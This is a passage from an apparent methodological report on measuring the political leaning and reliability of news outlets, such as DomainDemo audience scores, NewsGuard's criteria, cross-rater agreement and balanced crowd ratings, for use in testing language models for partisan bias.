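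If r is the share of Republicans in the panel who ever posted a link to a domain, and d is the share of Democrats who did, then the DomainDemo score is

(r − d) / (r + d).

A domain that 2% of Republicans and 4% of Democrats shared would score −0.33. CNN scores −0.13, which means a Republican was about 77% as likely as a Democrat to have shared it.

The score measures only who shared an outlet's links. The local Massachusetts site wickedlocal.com scores −0.39, further left than CNN, and the Oklahoma City station news9.com scores +0.30. These scores don't show that either outlet's reporting is partisan, because a site that covers school boards and road works will have a mostly Democratic audience in one state and a mostly Republican one in another.

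Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their score doesn't measure content, but cite earlier research that found audience and content leanings to be closely associated. Users of such scores sometimes overlook the difference between the two. For example, *Political Discourse on Social Media* (2018) used a Facebook score for 500 domains, based on the share of visitors who called themselves conservative, and treated a high score as a sign that the outlet's coverage was conservative.

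Sharing is also an imperfect sign of approval. The data include quote posts, so a Democrat who quotes a Fox News story to mock it counts toward Fox's Democratic audience. The panel ends in April 2022, so the score for any outlet that has changed sides since then is outdated.

The quality of an outlet's reporting can also change its audience score. Suppose an accurate newspaper reports a scandal in one party and that party's supporters stop sharing it. The newspaper's score moves towards the other party even though its standards haven't changed. Gentzkow and Shapiro's earlier model of reputation predicts this kind of reaction.

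### Editorial labels, and one rater for both scores

Organisations such as AllSides, Ad Fontes and Media Bias/Fact Check publish labels or scores based largely on people's judgements of an outlet. These ratings are convenient and easy to explain. AllSides sorts outlets into five groups from left to right. Ad Fontes gives outlets numerical scores. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) converted these scores, which ran from −38.5 to 38.5 in its data, into five groups and counted anything between −5.5 and 5.5 as neutral.

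Agreement between such labels and other measures is weaker evidence than it looks, because raters draw on the research. AllSides considers Groseclose's findings when it rates outlets, so any match between its labels and his scores partly reflects his influence on the ratings.

Evaluators face a more serious problem when one organisation scores both leaning and reliability. Suppose ten left-leaning and ten right-leaning outlets all deserve 80 out of 100 for accuracy, but a rater takes off 10 points for each step away from the centre. On the left, eight outlets are one step out and two are two steps out. On the right, those numbers are reversed. The left then averages 68 and the right 62. The 6-point difference comes entirely from the scoring rule, even though the rule applies the same deduction to both sides.

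If a model marks down outlets for being far from the centre, an evaluator who adjusts for these ratings will mistake this for a response to reliability. Conversely, raters who see an outlet publish false stories may place it further from the centre, which leaves the more careful outlets in the centre category. A comparison of centre and right outlets would then partly measure differences in reporting quality.

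Sometimes the definition of low credibility includes political leaning. Chen and colleagues set up neutral automated Twitter accounts that began by following different news sources, then measured how much low-credibility content reached them. Their list of 570 low-credibility sources included those that earlier researchers had labelled "hyperpartisan", "extreme left" or "extreme right". Almost 15% of the links shown to the accounts that started by following Breitbart came from the list. Some of those sources may be on it for their politics rather than their errors.

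Media Bias/Fact Check and Ad Fontes rate outlets for both political bias and reliability. Media Bias/Fact Check has counted political bias in its overall credibility rating, but it also publishes a separate grade for factual reporting. The factual grade is the safer choice for an evaluator, though the same organisation assigns both it and the bias rating. Ad Fontes analysts score the same articles for bias and reliability, so an article they find unfair may get worse scores on both scales even if no rule links the two.

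*The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) took both its credibility and leaning ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check. It found that AI search cited more low-credibility sources than traditional search did, and more right-leaning and centrist ones. These could be separate changes, or a single shift towards certain outlets that shows up on both scales. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* avoided this problem by pairing NewsGuard with DomainDemo.

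Leaning and reliability may be correlated even when the ratings come from separate sources, because accuracy may really differ between the sides. To check whether a shared rater adds to the correlation, an evaluator can correlate Media Bias/Fact Check's factual grades first with its own leaning labels and then with DomainDemo scores for the same outlets. A much weaker second correlation would suggest that the shared rater contributed to the first, although noise in DomainDemo's audience scores could also weaken it.

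### Where the centre lies

Even with a good measure, sorting outlets into left and right requires a dividing line. Yang and Menczer used zero on Robertson's audience score. They also tried 0.058, which they attribute to Chen and colleagues, who calibrated their alignment scores so that zero meant the political centre. Under DomainDemo's formula, a score of 0.058 would mean that Republicans were about 12% more likely than Democrats to share the outlet.

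The two thresholds gave similar results in Yang and Menczer's audit, but they won't always. Suppose a model gives ten left-leaning outlets an average rating of 0.80. Ten other outlets have leaning scores above zero. The model rates the three with leaning scores below 0.058 at 0.90 and the other seven at 0.60. The average rating for right-leaning outlets is then 0.69 if the threshold is zero, but 0.60 if it is 0.058.

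| Dividing line | Left average | Right average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.11 |
| 0.058 | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.22 |

The gap doubles although the model's ratings are the same.

The line could arguably also be moved the other way, because Democrats in the DomainDemo panel shared an average of 74.9 different domains each, against 54.5 for Republicans. A domain that appealed to both parties in proportion to these averages would score (54.5 − 74.9) / (54.5 + 74.9), or −0.16. By that standard, CNN's −0.13 would be slightly to the right of centre. This correction is rough, since the additional domains that Democrats share may be mostly obscure, but it shows that placing the centre at zero is a convention.

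The think-tank scores have the same problem. Groseclose and Milyo based their main estimate of the centre on Congress in 1995–1999. When they used the more liberal Congresses of 1975–1994, the estimate rose only four points, from 50 to 54. Eighteen outlets were still left of centre, but Fox's *Special Report* fell from fifth to fifteenth when outlets were ranked by how close they were to the centre.

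Changing the kind of measure can make a larger difference. A local newspaper with plain reporting and readers mostly from one party, for example, would be centrist by its wording but partisan by its audience. Budak and colleagues found small differences between articles, which suggests that this is also possible for national outlets. An evaluator who used wording might put such an outlet in the centre and leave it out of a left–right comparison, while one who used audience would count it as partisan.

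### Choosing a measure for a test

When an experiment puts different outlet names on the same text, the relevant leaning is the one people associate with each name, since a model is likely to have learned that association. Editorial labels and audience scores are both suitable measures of it. The safest outlets to use are those on which the two measures agree, and an evaluator should leave out outlets close to the dividing line.

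Blind reading is better for testing whether a model reacts to slanted writing when it can't see the outlet's name, because readers score the articles themselves. Phrase counts can extend this to more text, but Gentzkow and Shapiro's list reflects the arguments of 2005 and would need to be replaced with phrases from a recent Congress. Think-tank citations are hard to recommend for either purpose, because a preference for expert sources can look like a liberal slant.

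Audits of search-connected models involve thousands of domains, and often only audience scores cover enough of them. DomainDemo also scores how local each domain's audience is, so evaluators can analyse local outlets separately and avoid mistaking a region's politics for those of its newspapers. For outlets outside the United States, evaluators need a measure based on the parties in the outlet's own country. Groseclose and Milyo note that many people would consider Lieberman centrist or even right-leaning by world standards, which would put nearly all the outlets they studied right of centre.

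Evaluators comparing equally reliable outlets should take their measures of leaning and reliability from different organisations, and repeat the analysis with a second measure of leaning. If a model marks down outlets with conservative audiences but not those with conservative wording, the evaluator has evidence about how the model treats outlets that conservatives follow, but not enough to conclude that it is biased against conservative reporting.

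## What expert credibility ratings measure and why they are disputed

To compare left- and right-leaning outlets of equal reliability, an evaluator needs to know each outlet's reliability as well as its political leaning. Reliability scores usually come from organisations that rate news sites. These scores cover more than accuracy, and they have become a political issue in the United States, where conservatives accuse NewsGuard, the best-known rater, of unfairly marking down conservative outlets.

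### How NewsGuard builds a score

NewsGuard's analysts judge each site against nine criteria. The site passes or fails each one, and its score out of 100 is the sum of the points for the criteria it passes. NewsGuard's *Website Rating Process and Criteria* gives these weights as of April 2026:

| Criterion | Points | What a failure mainly shows |
|---|---|---|
| No significant level of false or seriously misleading content | 22 | Inaccuracy |
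| Responsible gathering and presentation of information | 18 | Inaccuracy or poor sourcing |
| Effective correction of errors | 12.5 | Uncorrected errors, or no corrections to find |
| Responsible handling of news and opinion | 12.5 | Poor labelling or undisclosed slant |
| No deceptive headlines | 10 | Inaccuracy |
| Disclosure of ownership and financing | 7.5 | Lack of transparency |
| Clear labelling of advertising | 7.5 | Lack of transparency |
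| Names of those in charge, and their conflicts of interest | 5 | Lack of transparency |
| Names of authors, with contact or biographical details | 5 | Lack of transparency |

NewsGuard counts the first five of its nine criteria (75 points) as credibility and the other four (25 points) as transparency. It calls sites that score below 60 unreliable and sites that score from 75 to 99 "generally credible". A site gets full points for any criterion that doesn't apply to it, so a site without advertising still gets the 7.5 points for labelling advertising.

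All-or-nothing marking makes the scores coarse. Two sites that published almost the same number of false stories can score 22 points apart if only one passes the criterion. NewsGuard acknowledges the loss of precision but considers partial credit unworkable when people have to rate thousands of sites.

The criteria also overlap. Failing the first is a listed reason for failing the second, and a site can also lose the points for headlines and corrections because of false claims. A single judgement that a site's main claims are false could lower its score from 100 to 37.5. The low score is deserved if that judgement is sound, but if an analyst got a contested issue wrong, the same mistake can be counted under up to four criteria.

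Before publishing a failing mark, the analyst asks the site for comment. At least one senior editor and the company's co-chief executives review every rating. This review should make the ratings more consistent, but it also lets the same few people influence all of them, so any political bias they share will not average out over thousands of sites.

### What the score includes besides accuracy

Suppose one site publishes enough false stories to fail NewsGuard's first criterion but passes the other eight. It would score 78, which NewsGuard calls generally credible. A second site is accurate, but it issued no corrections last year, mixes news with opinion and fails all four transparency criteria. It would score 50, which NewsGuard calls unreliable.

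An evaluator who matched outlets on total score would compare the second site with much less accurate ones. This becomes a political problem if outlets on one political side more often fail criteria that have little to do with accuracy, which could happen in several ways.

The criterion on news and opinion is the most obvious way the ratings could favour one side. A site can fail it by using opinionated language in news stories, or by choosing stories one-sidedly without disclosing its point of view. A site that openly calls itself conservative or progressive can pass. If right-leaning sites mix reporting with commentary more often, they will lose 12.5 points more often, even if they report nothing false. The criterion could also favour the right, because an outlet that considers its left-leaning news judgement neutral has no reason to disclose it and should fail. But it will fail only if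 the analyst notices the slant, and people may notice one-sided story selection more easily when it goes against their own views.

NewsGuard's standard for corrections could also create a difference in scores between political sides. NewsGuard looks for at least one correction a year. It exempts sites less than a year old, but an established small site that made no errors worth correcting could still fail. A side with more small sites would then lose more points. Sites also lose points if their writers use pseudonyms, even when the writers have good reason to fear reprisals. NewsGuard accepts that this is a weakness, since otherwise excellent sites in dangerous countries score 95 instead of 100. The weakness is particularly relevant to evaluators working outside the United States.

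A site's relationship with the rater may also affect its score. NewsGuard says more than 2,000 sites have improved their practices after dealing with it. Publishers who regard NewsGuard as hostile are presumably less willing to take its advice, so distrust of the rater could lower one side's scores.

The accuracy criteria also require political judgement. Analysts must decide which claims are important enough to check, what counts as credible evidence against them, and when missing context makes a story seriously misleading. Gentzkow and Shapiro's model of reputation implies that a rater who starts with a mistaken belief about the facts will think worse of the outlets that got them right.

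### How the other main raters differ

Media Bias/Fact Check grades factual reporting on a ten-point scale where higher numbers are worse. According to *Current engagement with unreliable sites from web search driven by navigational search*, a score of 7 or more means "low" or "very low", and low-rated sites rarely use credible sources. The grade therefore reflects how a site sources its stories as well as how many errors it makes.

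At Ad Fontes, at least three analysts score each article, with a balance of analysts who describe their own views as left, right and centre. Article scores can show variation within an outlet that a site-wide pass or fail would hide, but the outlet's average depends on which articles the analysts read. A sample with many opinion columns could give a newspaper a worse average than its news articles alone would.

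These differences make the choice of rater important. NewsGuard deducts points from an accurate site if its authors are anonymous. A site that carefully labels its fierce commentary can pass NewsGuard's test on opinion and still get a poor bias score from Ad Fontes.

### How far raters agree

Despite their different methods, the raters put sites in a broadly similar order. *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, 2023) compared six sets of ratings. Three came from NewsGuard, Media Bias/Fact Check and Ad Fontes. The others were the scores that eight professional fact-checkers gave 60 sites, a compilation of several published lists of problematic sites, and the Iffy index of 1,388 unreliable sites. After every set was converted to a scale from 0 to 1, correlations between pairs of sets ranged from 0.32 to 0.86.

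The rating sets covered very different numbers of sites, from 60 for the fact-checkers to 8,178 for NewsGuard. To fill the gaps, Lin and colleagues trained a model to predict each site's missing ratings from its existing ones. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation between sites. This combination accounted for 68% of the variation and gave a single rating for each of 11,520 domains. The published version leaves out NewsGuard, whose terms forbid publishing aggregates that include its scores, but including it changed the results very little.

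Here are some of the ratings, with gaps where NewsGuard's terms prevented publication:

| Site | NewsGuard | Media Bias/Fact Check | Ad Fontes | Fact-checkers | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Chicago Tribune | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Common Dreams | – | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.54 |
| Fox News | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
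| Breitbart | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Newsmax | – | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.14 | 0.29 |

Raters agree much more on the overall ranking of sites than on particular sites. Common Dreams, a progressive site, gets 0.75 from Media Bias/Fact Check and 0.03 from the fact-checkers. Cut-offs don't transfer between scales either. With a cut-off of 0.60, Fox News is unreliable by NewsGuard's rating and reliable by Ad Fontes's. The same cut-off would classify 80% of the fact-checkers' sites as unreliable but only 29% of Ad Fontes's, partly because the fact-checkers' list was chosen to include many fake and hyperpartisan sites.

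The combined rating appeals to evaluators because it's free and covers so many sites, but it reflects political bias scores as well as reliability. Lin and colleagues used 16 sets of scores in the analysis, since some raters score several qualities. Two sets are for lack of political bias, and four more are averages or minimums that include those scores. A site far from the political centre can therefore get a lower combined rating without being less accurate.

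The six sets are also less independent than they look, because the Iffy index consists of sites that Media Bias/Fact Check rated low in credibility. Lin and colleagues also had several versions of the filled-in data and chose the one with the highest average correlation between raters. That choice favours agreement, so the correlations from the original ratings, quoted above, are better evidence of how far the raters agree.

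### Why agreement cannot rule out a shared bias

Agreement among raters is good evidence against one kind of error, a bias peculiar to a single rater. NewsGuard and Ad Fontes both rate Breitbart low, for example, and Ad Fontes includes right-leaning analysts on its panels. Critics who blame the low ratings of some conservative sites on one company's quirks therefore have to explain why other raters reach similar results.

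Agreement says much less about errors that the raters have in common. Suppose each rating of a right-leaning outlet is

rating = reliability − shared bias + the rater's own error,

and ratings of left-leaning outlets have no bias term. Averaging many raters shrinks the last term, because one rater's overestimate tends to offset another's underestimate. The shared bias stays exactly as large as it was.

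A shared bias can even increase agreement. Take equal numbers of left and right outlets, with the same average reliability on both sides and a standard deviation of 15 points. Each rater's own errors have a standard deviation of 10. If the raters are unbiased, the correlation between any two of them is

15² / (15² + 10²) = 0.69.

Now let every rater take 20 points off every right-leaning outlet. This adds 100 to the variation that the raters have in common (half of 20, squared), and the correlation becomes

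(15² + 100) / (15² + 100 + 10²) = 0.76.

Averaging six such raters would reduce the random error from 10 points to about 4, but right-leaning outlets' scores would still be 20 points too low. Anyone who looked only at the correlations would trust the biased raters more.

Raters could share a bias without coordinating, since they may rely on the same fact-checks, have trained in similar newsrooms, or know one another's verdicts. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that any bias shared by all their sources will carry over into the combined rating. They take the agreement among raters as a sign that the differences in quality may be real, which is reasonable, but agreement doesn't test whether the raters share a political bias.

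Adding more raters of the same kind won't solve this. Science Feedback's *Consensus Credibility Scores*, another combined dataset, includes lists only from raters who have explicitly committed to non-partisanship and show no evidence of having broken that commitment. The lists must also be used in reputable places such as peer-reviewed research or newspapers of record. These rules exclude openly partisan lists, but they also exclude any rater those institutions distrust, so the dataset is unlikely to reveal a mistake the institutions share. Evidence on shared bias has to come from outside the group, either from checks of the outlets' claims or from raters with different politics.

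### The dispute over NewsGuard's averages

The most quoted figure against NewsGuard comes from the Media Research Center, a conservative group that campaigns against what it sees as media falsehoods and censorship. Vazquez (2023), in *NewsGuard Ratings System STILL Heavily Biased in Favor of Left-Wing Media Outlets*, reported that liberal outlets scored 25 points higher on average than right-leaning ones and treated the gap as proof of bias.

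This raw gap can't show that a rater is biased, for the same reason it can't show that a model is. Suppose a neutral rater gives accurate sites 90 points and inaccurate ones 40. If 80% of left-leaning sites and 30% of right-leaning sites are accurate, the averages are 80 and 55, a gap of 25 points with no bias. Now suppose half the right-leaning sites are accurate. A neutral rater would give the right an average of 65, and a rater who took 10 points off every right-leaning site would give it 55. The gap is again 25 points, but 10 of them come from bias.

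Average ratings also depend on which outlets are included. If ten right-leaning sites average 70 points, adding three fringe sites with 10 points each lowers the average to about 56. Adding similar sites on the left would have the same effect, so the two sides' averages are hard to compare without a rule for which sites to include.

NewsGuard denies favouring either side and sets out its defence in its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026). Its criteria are public and, it argues, have nothing to do with politics. Some conservative outlets score higher than comparable liberal ones: Fox News scores above MSNBC, the Washington Examiner above the Daily Beast, and the Daily Caller above Daily Kos. One advocacy group accused NewsGuard of bias against conservatives, and within months another accused it of bias towards them. Newsmax, its most persistent critic, scores below other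 conservative outlets that compete with it for advertisers.

These replies have the same weakness as the accusation. A rater who took 10 points off every conservative site would still put one that deserved 85 above a liberal site that deserved 70, so the pairs don't rule out a penalty. They do show that the rater doesn't always rank liberal sites above conservative ones. Newsmax's position below Fox News doesn't rule out a penalty either, because a flat penalty leaves the order of conservative sites unchanged. Complaints from both sides are compatible with a bias towards either, since a low-rated outlet has a reason to complain whether or not it deserves its rating.

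Lin and colleagues' rating, which combines scores from raters other than NewsGuard, offers a partial check on the pairs. It also puts the Daily Caller (0.47) above Daily Kos (0.41), but it puts MSNBC (0.59) above Fox News (0.53). On that second pair, NewsGuard rates the conservative outlet more favorably than the other raters do. The combined ratings date from 2022 and include bias scores, so this is only weak evidence against the accusation that NewsGuard is biased against conservative outlets.

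A better test would examine individual claims. Researchers could collect false stories of similar seriousness from outlets on both sides, check whether NewsGuard's analysts counted them equally, and look for false stories the analysts had missed. Breaking the gap down by criterion would help a little, because anyone can check whether a site names its owner, but deciding whether a story is "egregiously misleading" requires judgement. A gap concentrated in the criteria that require judgement would justify a closer look, though real differences in accuracy would produce the same pattern.

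### Ratings for AI companies

In June 2026 the argument spread to language models. *A Media Watchdog Is Helping To Program AI Models* (Sibarium, 2026), published in the conservative Washington Free Beacon, reported that NewsGuard had offered its ratings to AI companies since February 2023. NewsGuard encouraged developers to use them in supervised learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from examples of good outputs. The article's main complaint was that NewsGuard rates China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, more than twice as reliable as Newsmax.

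The scoring rules can produce a result like this. A site that fails only the two heaviest criteria gets 60 points, while one that fails all five credibility criteria but passes the transparency ones gets 25, even though both publish a significant amount of false content. These scores are illustrations, not the grades of the two newspapers. One can fairly object that a state newspaper shouldn't gain much trust by naming its owner and labelling its advertisements. But that is an objection to the weights, and one comparison between a Chinese and an American outlet is weak evidence of how NewsGuard treats the American left and right.

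Sibarium also notes that NewsGuard's co-founder Steven Brill suggested in 2020 that the New York Post's story about Hunter Biden's laptop was a hoax. NewsGuard's chief executives review every score, so an early judgement on a contested story could affect the ratings of all the outlets that ran it, though Brill's remark was not itself a rating.

NewsGuard's *Global Leader in Information Reliability* lists "top AI companies" among the users of its data. It is unclear which models have learned from the ratings and how strongly, and a company could equally license the data to filter search results or check a finished model.

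### The legal record

The dispute has also reached the courts, though no court has decided whether the ratings are politically biased. In May 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law, demanded records from NewsGuard going back to 2018. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had already accused the company of leading advertising boycotts that censored conservative media. Ferguson later defended the demand in *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand*, describing it as one of 17 outstanding demands in an inquiry into whether advertisers and agencies had illegally agreed to withhold advertising from certain publishers.

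In September 2025 the FTC approved a merger between the advertising groups Omnicom and Interpublic. Its order barred the merged company from relying on ratings that reflect "viewpoints as to the veracity of news reporting" or "adherence to journalistic standards or ethics". R Street Institute's *A First Amendment Win*, a commentary critical of the FTC, says the draft order contained no such clause until Newsmax asked for one.

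NewsGuard sued in February 2026, arguing that the FTC was punishing it for protected speech. U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings* reports that the FTC withdrew its demand in April, after settlements had placed similar limits on the agencies Dentsu, WPP and Publicis, with an exception for advertisers who explicitly request such ratings. The judge then refused a preliminary injunction because NewsGuard had not shown irreparable harm, but allowed the company to ask again. NewsGuard appealed, and Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* reports that at the October 2026 hearing the appeals court questioned NewsGuard's lawyer about what harm the FTC's actions had caused. No ruling had appeared by early December, and the merger condition remained in place.

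These legal disputes are not evidence about the quality of the ratings. NewsGuard argues that the FTC's actions would be unconstitutional even if its ratings were biased. In 2025 a federal court dismissed a defamation suit by Consortium News, a left-leaning site with a low score, on the ground that the ratings were protected opinion, which can still be wrong.

### Using the ratings to test a model

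Evaluators can make NewsGuard's ratings more useful by using the separate criteria, which NewsGuard's *News Reliability Ratings* lists as part of the data it sells. Counting only false content, responsible reporting and headlines gives a score out of 50. On this measure, the site that failed only the false-content test gets 28 points, or 56%, and the accurate site with poor transparency gets 100%, which reverses their order by total score. Corrections are better left out of the main measure, since a site can fail that test by having made no errors. The remaining criteria still depend on analysts' judgement, so this measure avoids the total score's mixture of qualities but does not remove any political bias.

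The analysis is also worth repeating with a second rater, as *Current engagement with unreliable sites from web search driven by navigational search* does with NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check. If the gap between left and right changes a lot, the result depends on the choice of rater. If it stays the same, both raters may be right, or they may share a bias. The ratings should date from about the same time as the model's training or the articles it cites, because sites and rating criteria change.

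Circularity is a harder problem. A model trained on NewsGuard's ratings will tend to agree with NewsGuard, and this agreement is no evidence that either is accurate. Using the same ratings to check the model for bias then gives misleading results.

Suppose a rater takes 10 points off every right-leaning outlet, whatever its accuracy, and a model's trust in an outlet depends partly on this rating and partly on the outlet's true reliability. An evaluator then compares left- and right-leaning outlets with the same rating. A right-leaning outlet rated 70 deserves 80, since the rater took off 10 points, while a left-leaning outlet rated 70 deserves 70.

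| Weight the model gives the rating | Points it takes off the right at equal reliability | Gap the evaluator finds at equal ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 10 points in favour of the right |
| 50% | 5 | 5 points in favour of the right |
| 80% | 8 | 2 points in favour of the right |
| 100% | 10 | None |

The model that completely copies the biased ratings gets a perfect result, while the model that judges every outlet correctly looks the most partisan. A developer who used this test to improve a model would train it to copy the rater.

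Evaluators should therefore ask developers whether credibility ratings played any part in training, search or the model's instructions. If the answer is no, the problem is smaller but still exists, because a model can learn ratings from the web, where Media Bias/Fact Check publishes its verdicts and Lin and colleagues' combined ratings are free to download. The fairness check needs at least one measure of reliability that the model is unlikely to have learned, such as new fact-checks of recent articles by people who can't see the outlet's name.

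An evaluator can use changes in NewsGuard's ratings to check whether a model has copied them. NewsGuard keeps a history of each site's scores, so the evaluator can find sites whose scores rose only because they began to name their owners or authors, without any improvement in accuracy. If later versions of a model rate these sites as more reliable than earlier versions did, but show no such increase for similar sites with unchanged scores, the model has probably learned the ratings or the same ideas about transparency. The evaluator would need many such sites, because each change is worth only 5 or 7.5 points and the model versions may differ in many other ways.

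## Reliability measures that draw on both political sides

When people distrust expert raters, researchers can instead ask ordinary people from both parties. A *politically balanced panel* gives each side equal weight, no matter how many people from each take part. Researchers have used such panels to rate news sites, and X (formerly Twitter) uses a related rule to decide which corrections to show beneath posts.

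### Averaging Democrats and Republicans

The psychologists Gordon Pennycook and David Rand tested the idea in *Fighting misinformation on social media using crowdsourced judgments of news source quality* (2019). They asked 1,010 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and 970 people recruited through the survey company Lucid how familiar they were with 60 news sites and how much they trusted each one. About a third of the sites were mainstream, and the rest were either hyperpartisan, such as Breitbart and Daily Kos, or known for publishing blatantly false stories.

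Pennycook and Rand weighted the two parties' ratings equally. MIT News' *Want to squelch fake news?* gives each party's average ratings from one survey, on a scale from 1 to 5. The last column is the midpoint between the two parties' averages.

| Sites | Democrats | Republicans | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream outlets | 2.9 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Fox News | 2.4 | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| Hyperpartisan sites | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
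| Fake news sites | 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.8 |

Republicans and Democrats disagreed about mainstream outlets, but both distrusted hyperpartisan and fake news sites. Republicans trusted MSNBC more than Breitbart, and Democrats trusted Fox News more than Daily Kos. With the two parties' ratings weighted equally, every mainstream outlet but one scored above every hyperpartisan and fake news site in both surveys. These balanced ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with professional fact-checkers' ratings.

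This makes it hard to argue that fact-checkers give fringe sites low ratings only because the fact-checkers are liberal. It is weaker evidence about how to rank established outlets, because a wide gap between categories can produce a high correlation by itself. Suppose the panel rates 20 mainstream sites an average of 0.8 points higher than the other 40, with a standard deviation of 0.2 within each category. Fact-checkers, using a scale from 0 to 1, rate the mainstream sites an average of 0.6 higher, with a standard deviation of 0.1 within each category. Even if the two sets of ratings were unrelated within each category, their correlation across all 60 sites would be 0.83.

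The choice of raters matters for Fox News. Its midpoint in the panel's ratings is above the mainstream average, but the fact-checkers in Lin and colleagues' comparison rated it far below the New York Times. A model that trusts Fox less than most mainstream outlets could look reasonable by the fact-checkers' ratings and partisan by the panel's.

The panel's rating of Fox may not be the fairer one. Democrats rated the mainstream outlets 0.5 points above Fox, while Republicans rated Fox 0.9 points above them. When the two sides are weighted equally, Fox is 0.2 points ahead because the Republican preference was stronger. Equal weighting cancels partisan bias only if both sides are biased by the same amount, and the averages can't show whether they are.

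### What people know about an outlet

Lay raters may also be judging familiarity. People tend to distrust outlets they haven't heard of, so a careful new local site could score almost as badly as a fake one. If one side has more small or new outlets, that will lower its average score.

Facebook planned in 2018 to count ratings only from people who knew an outlet. Pennycook and Rand found that this made the crowd much worse at separating good sites from bad ones. Rand's explanation was that the people who know fake news sites are mostly the people who like them. On average, then, not having heard of a site is useful evidence that it is unreliable, but it is misleading for a good site that few people know.

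Pennycook and Rand suggest showing people sample articles before they rate an outlet. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021) asked people to rate articles instead of outlets. Each participant judged the accuracy of 20 articles from a set of 207, using only the headline and opening lines, and professional fact-checkers rated the whole set. The ratings of small, politically balanced groups could predict whether most fact-checkers would call a headline true. An evaluator could copy this design with the outlet's name hidden. But readers who see only a headline and a few lines are mostly judging plausibility, so they can mistake a well-written fabrication for a true story.

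Balancing ratings from both parties doesn't correct mistakes that both parties make. If Democrats and Republicans believe the same false story, an outlet that correctly disputes it may lose trust on both sides.

### Suspensions on Twitter

Balanced ratings have been most useful in a dispute much like the one over language models. After the 2020 US election, Twitter suspended far more of Donald Trump's supporters than Joe Biden's, and critics attributed the difference to political bias. *Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (Mosleh, 2024) describes a *Nature* study that examined this explanation.

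Mosleh and four co-authors identified 100,000 people who had shared election hashtags in October 2020. They drew a random sample of 9,000, half of whom had shared #Trump2020 and half #VoteBidenHarris2020. By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group.

The team then looked at the news links these people had shared in the month before the election. The Trump group had shared four times as many links to low-quality outlets, based on eight fact-checkers' ratings of 60 sites. Ratings from politically balanced panels led to the same conclusion. According to Slashdot's *Social Media Sanctions Hit Conservatives More, But Due to Content Sharing*, the Trump group also shared more links to sites that Republican-only panels considered untrustworthy, a result that liberal bias among raters can't explain.

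Seven other datasets, covering 2016 to 2023 and including people in 16 countries, showed similar links between conservatism and sharing low-quality news. The Twitter users were unusually active in politics, though, so the results don't describe conservatives in general.

The team also simulated politically neutral enforcement. According to the study's chart caption, quoted by Iyer (2024) in *New Studies Shed Light on Misinformation, News Consumption, and Content Moderation*, neutral policies "will lead to political asymmetries in suspension rates". Suppose, for example, that each link to a low-quality site carries a 1% chance of suspension, regardless of the sharer's politics. Someone who shares 5 such links has a 4.9% chance of suspension, and someone who shares 20 has an 18.2% chance. If members of one political group each shared 5 links and members of another each shared 20, the second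 group would be suspended 3.7 times as often.

Those percentages are close to Twitter's real ones, but this doesn't mean Twitter followed such a rule. A platform that ignored links and suspended 4.9% of one side and 18.2% of the other would produce the same totals. To tell the two apart, a researcher would have to compare Trump and Biden supporters who shared similar material. Even then, the two groups might differ in other ways that led to suspensions. For example, the nine months included the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol, and Twitter may have suspended some accounts for reasons unrelated to news links.

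Mosleh and colleagues rightly conclude that unequal suspensions aren't evidence of bias when behaviour also differs, but that their analysis doesn't rule bias out. Rand adds that the argument would be the same if liberals had shared more misinformation and lost more accounts.

### How Community Notes chooses corrections

Most posts contain no links, so outlet ratings can't assess them. Community Notes, X's correction system, deals with individual claims. Users write notes on posts they consider misleading, other users rate the notes, and X displays a note only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

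Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, set out the original rule, named after the system's first version. It predicts each rating, where 1 means helpful and 0 means unhelpful, as

rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n.

Here μ is a baseline, i_u is how generous the rater is, and i_n is how helpful the note is after accounting for viewpoints. f_u is the rater's viewpoint and f_n is the note's, and their product is positive when the two are on the same side. The system estimates viewpoints from the pattern of ratings, without data on party membership, and *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) notes that these viewpoints line up closely with left and right.

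Suppose that 90 raters are on the left (f_u = −1) and 10 are on the right (f_u = +1), and that the baseline plus generosity is 0.3 for every rater.

| | Partisan note | Bridging note |
|---|---|---|
| Left raters who find it helpful | 95% | 80% |
| Right raters who find it helpful | 15% | 80% |
| All raters who find it helpful | 87% | 80% |
| Note's viewpoint, f_n | −0.40 | 0 |
| Note's helpfulness, i_n | 0.25 | 0.50 |

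An earlier version of the system required 84% of ratings to be helpful, so it would have shown the partisan note and rejected the other. The newer rule required i_n to be at least 0.40, which reverses both decisions. The real calculation also penalises large values, five times as heavily for i_n as for the viewpoints, so a note gets credit for being helpful only when shared politics can't easily explain its support. X has since added more models and checks.

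### Why more Republican posts received notes

In *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025) used this system to compare the parties without relying on expert verdicts. They studied notes on English-language posts from January 2023 to June 2024 and inferred each poster's party mainly from the accounts the poster followed.

| | Republican posts | Democratic posts | Ratio |
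|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the 218,382 proposed notes | 60.05% | 39.95% | 1.5 |
| Share of proposed notes that reached helpful status | 10.41% | 6.78% | 1.5 |
| Helpful notes | 13,658 | 5,911 | 2.3 |

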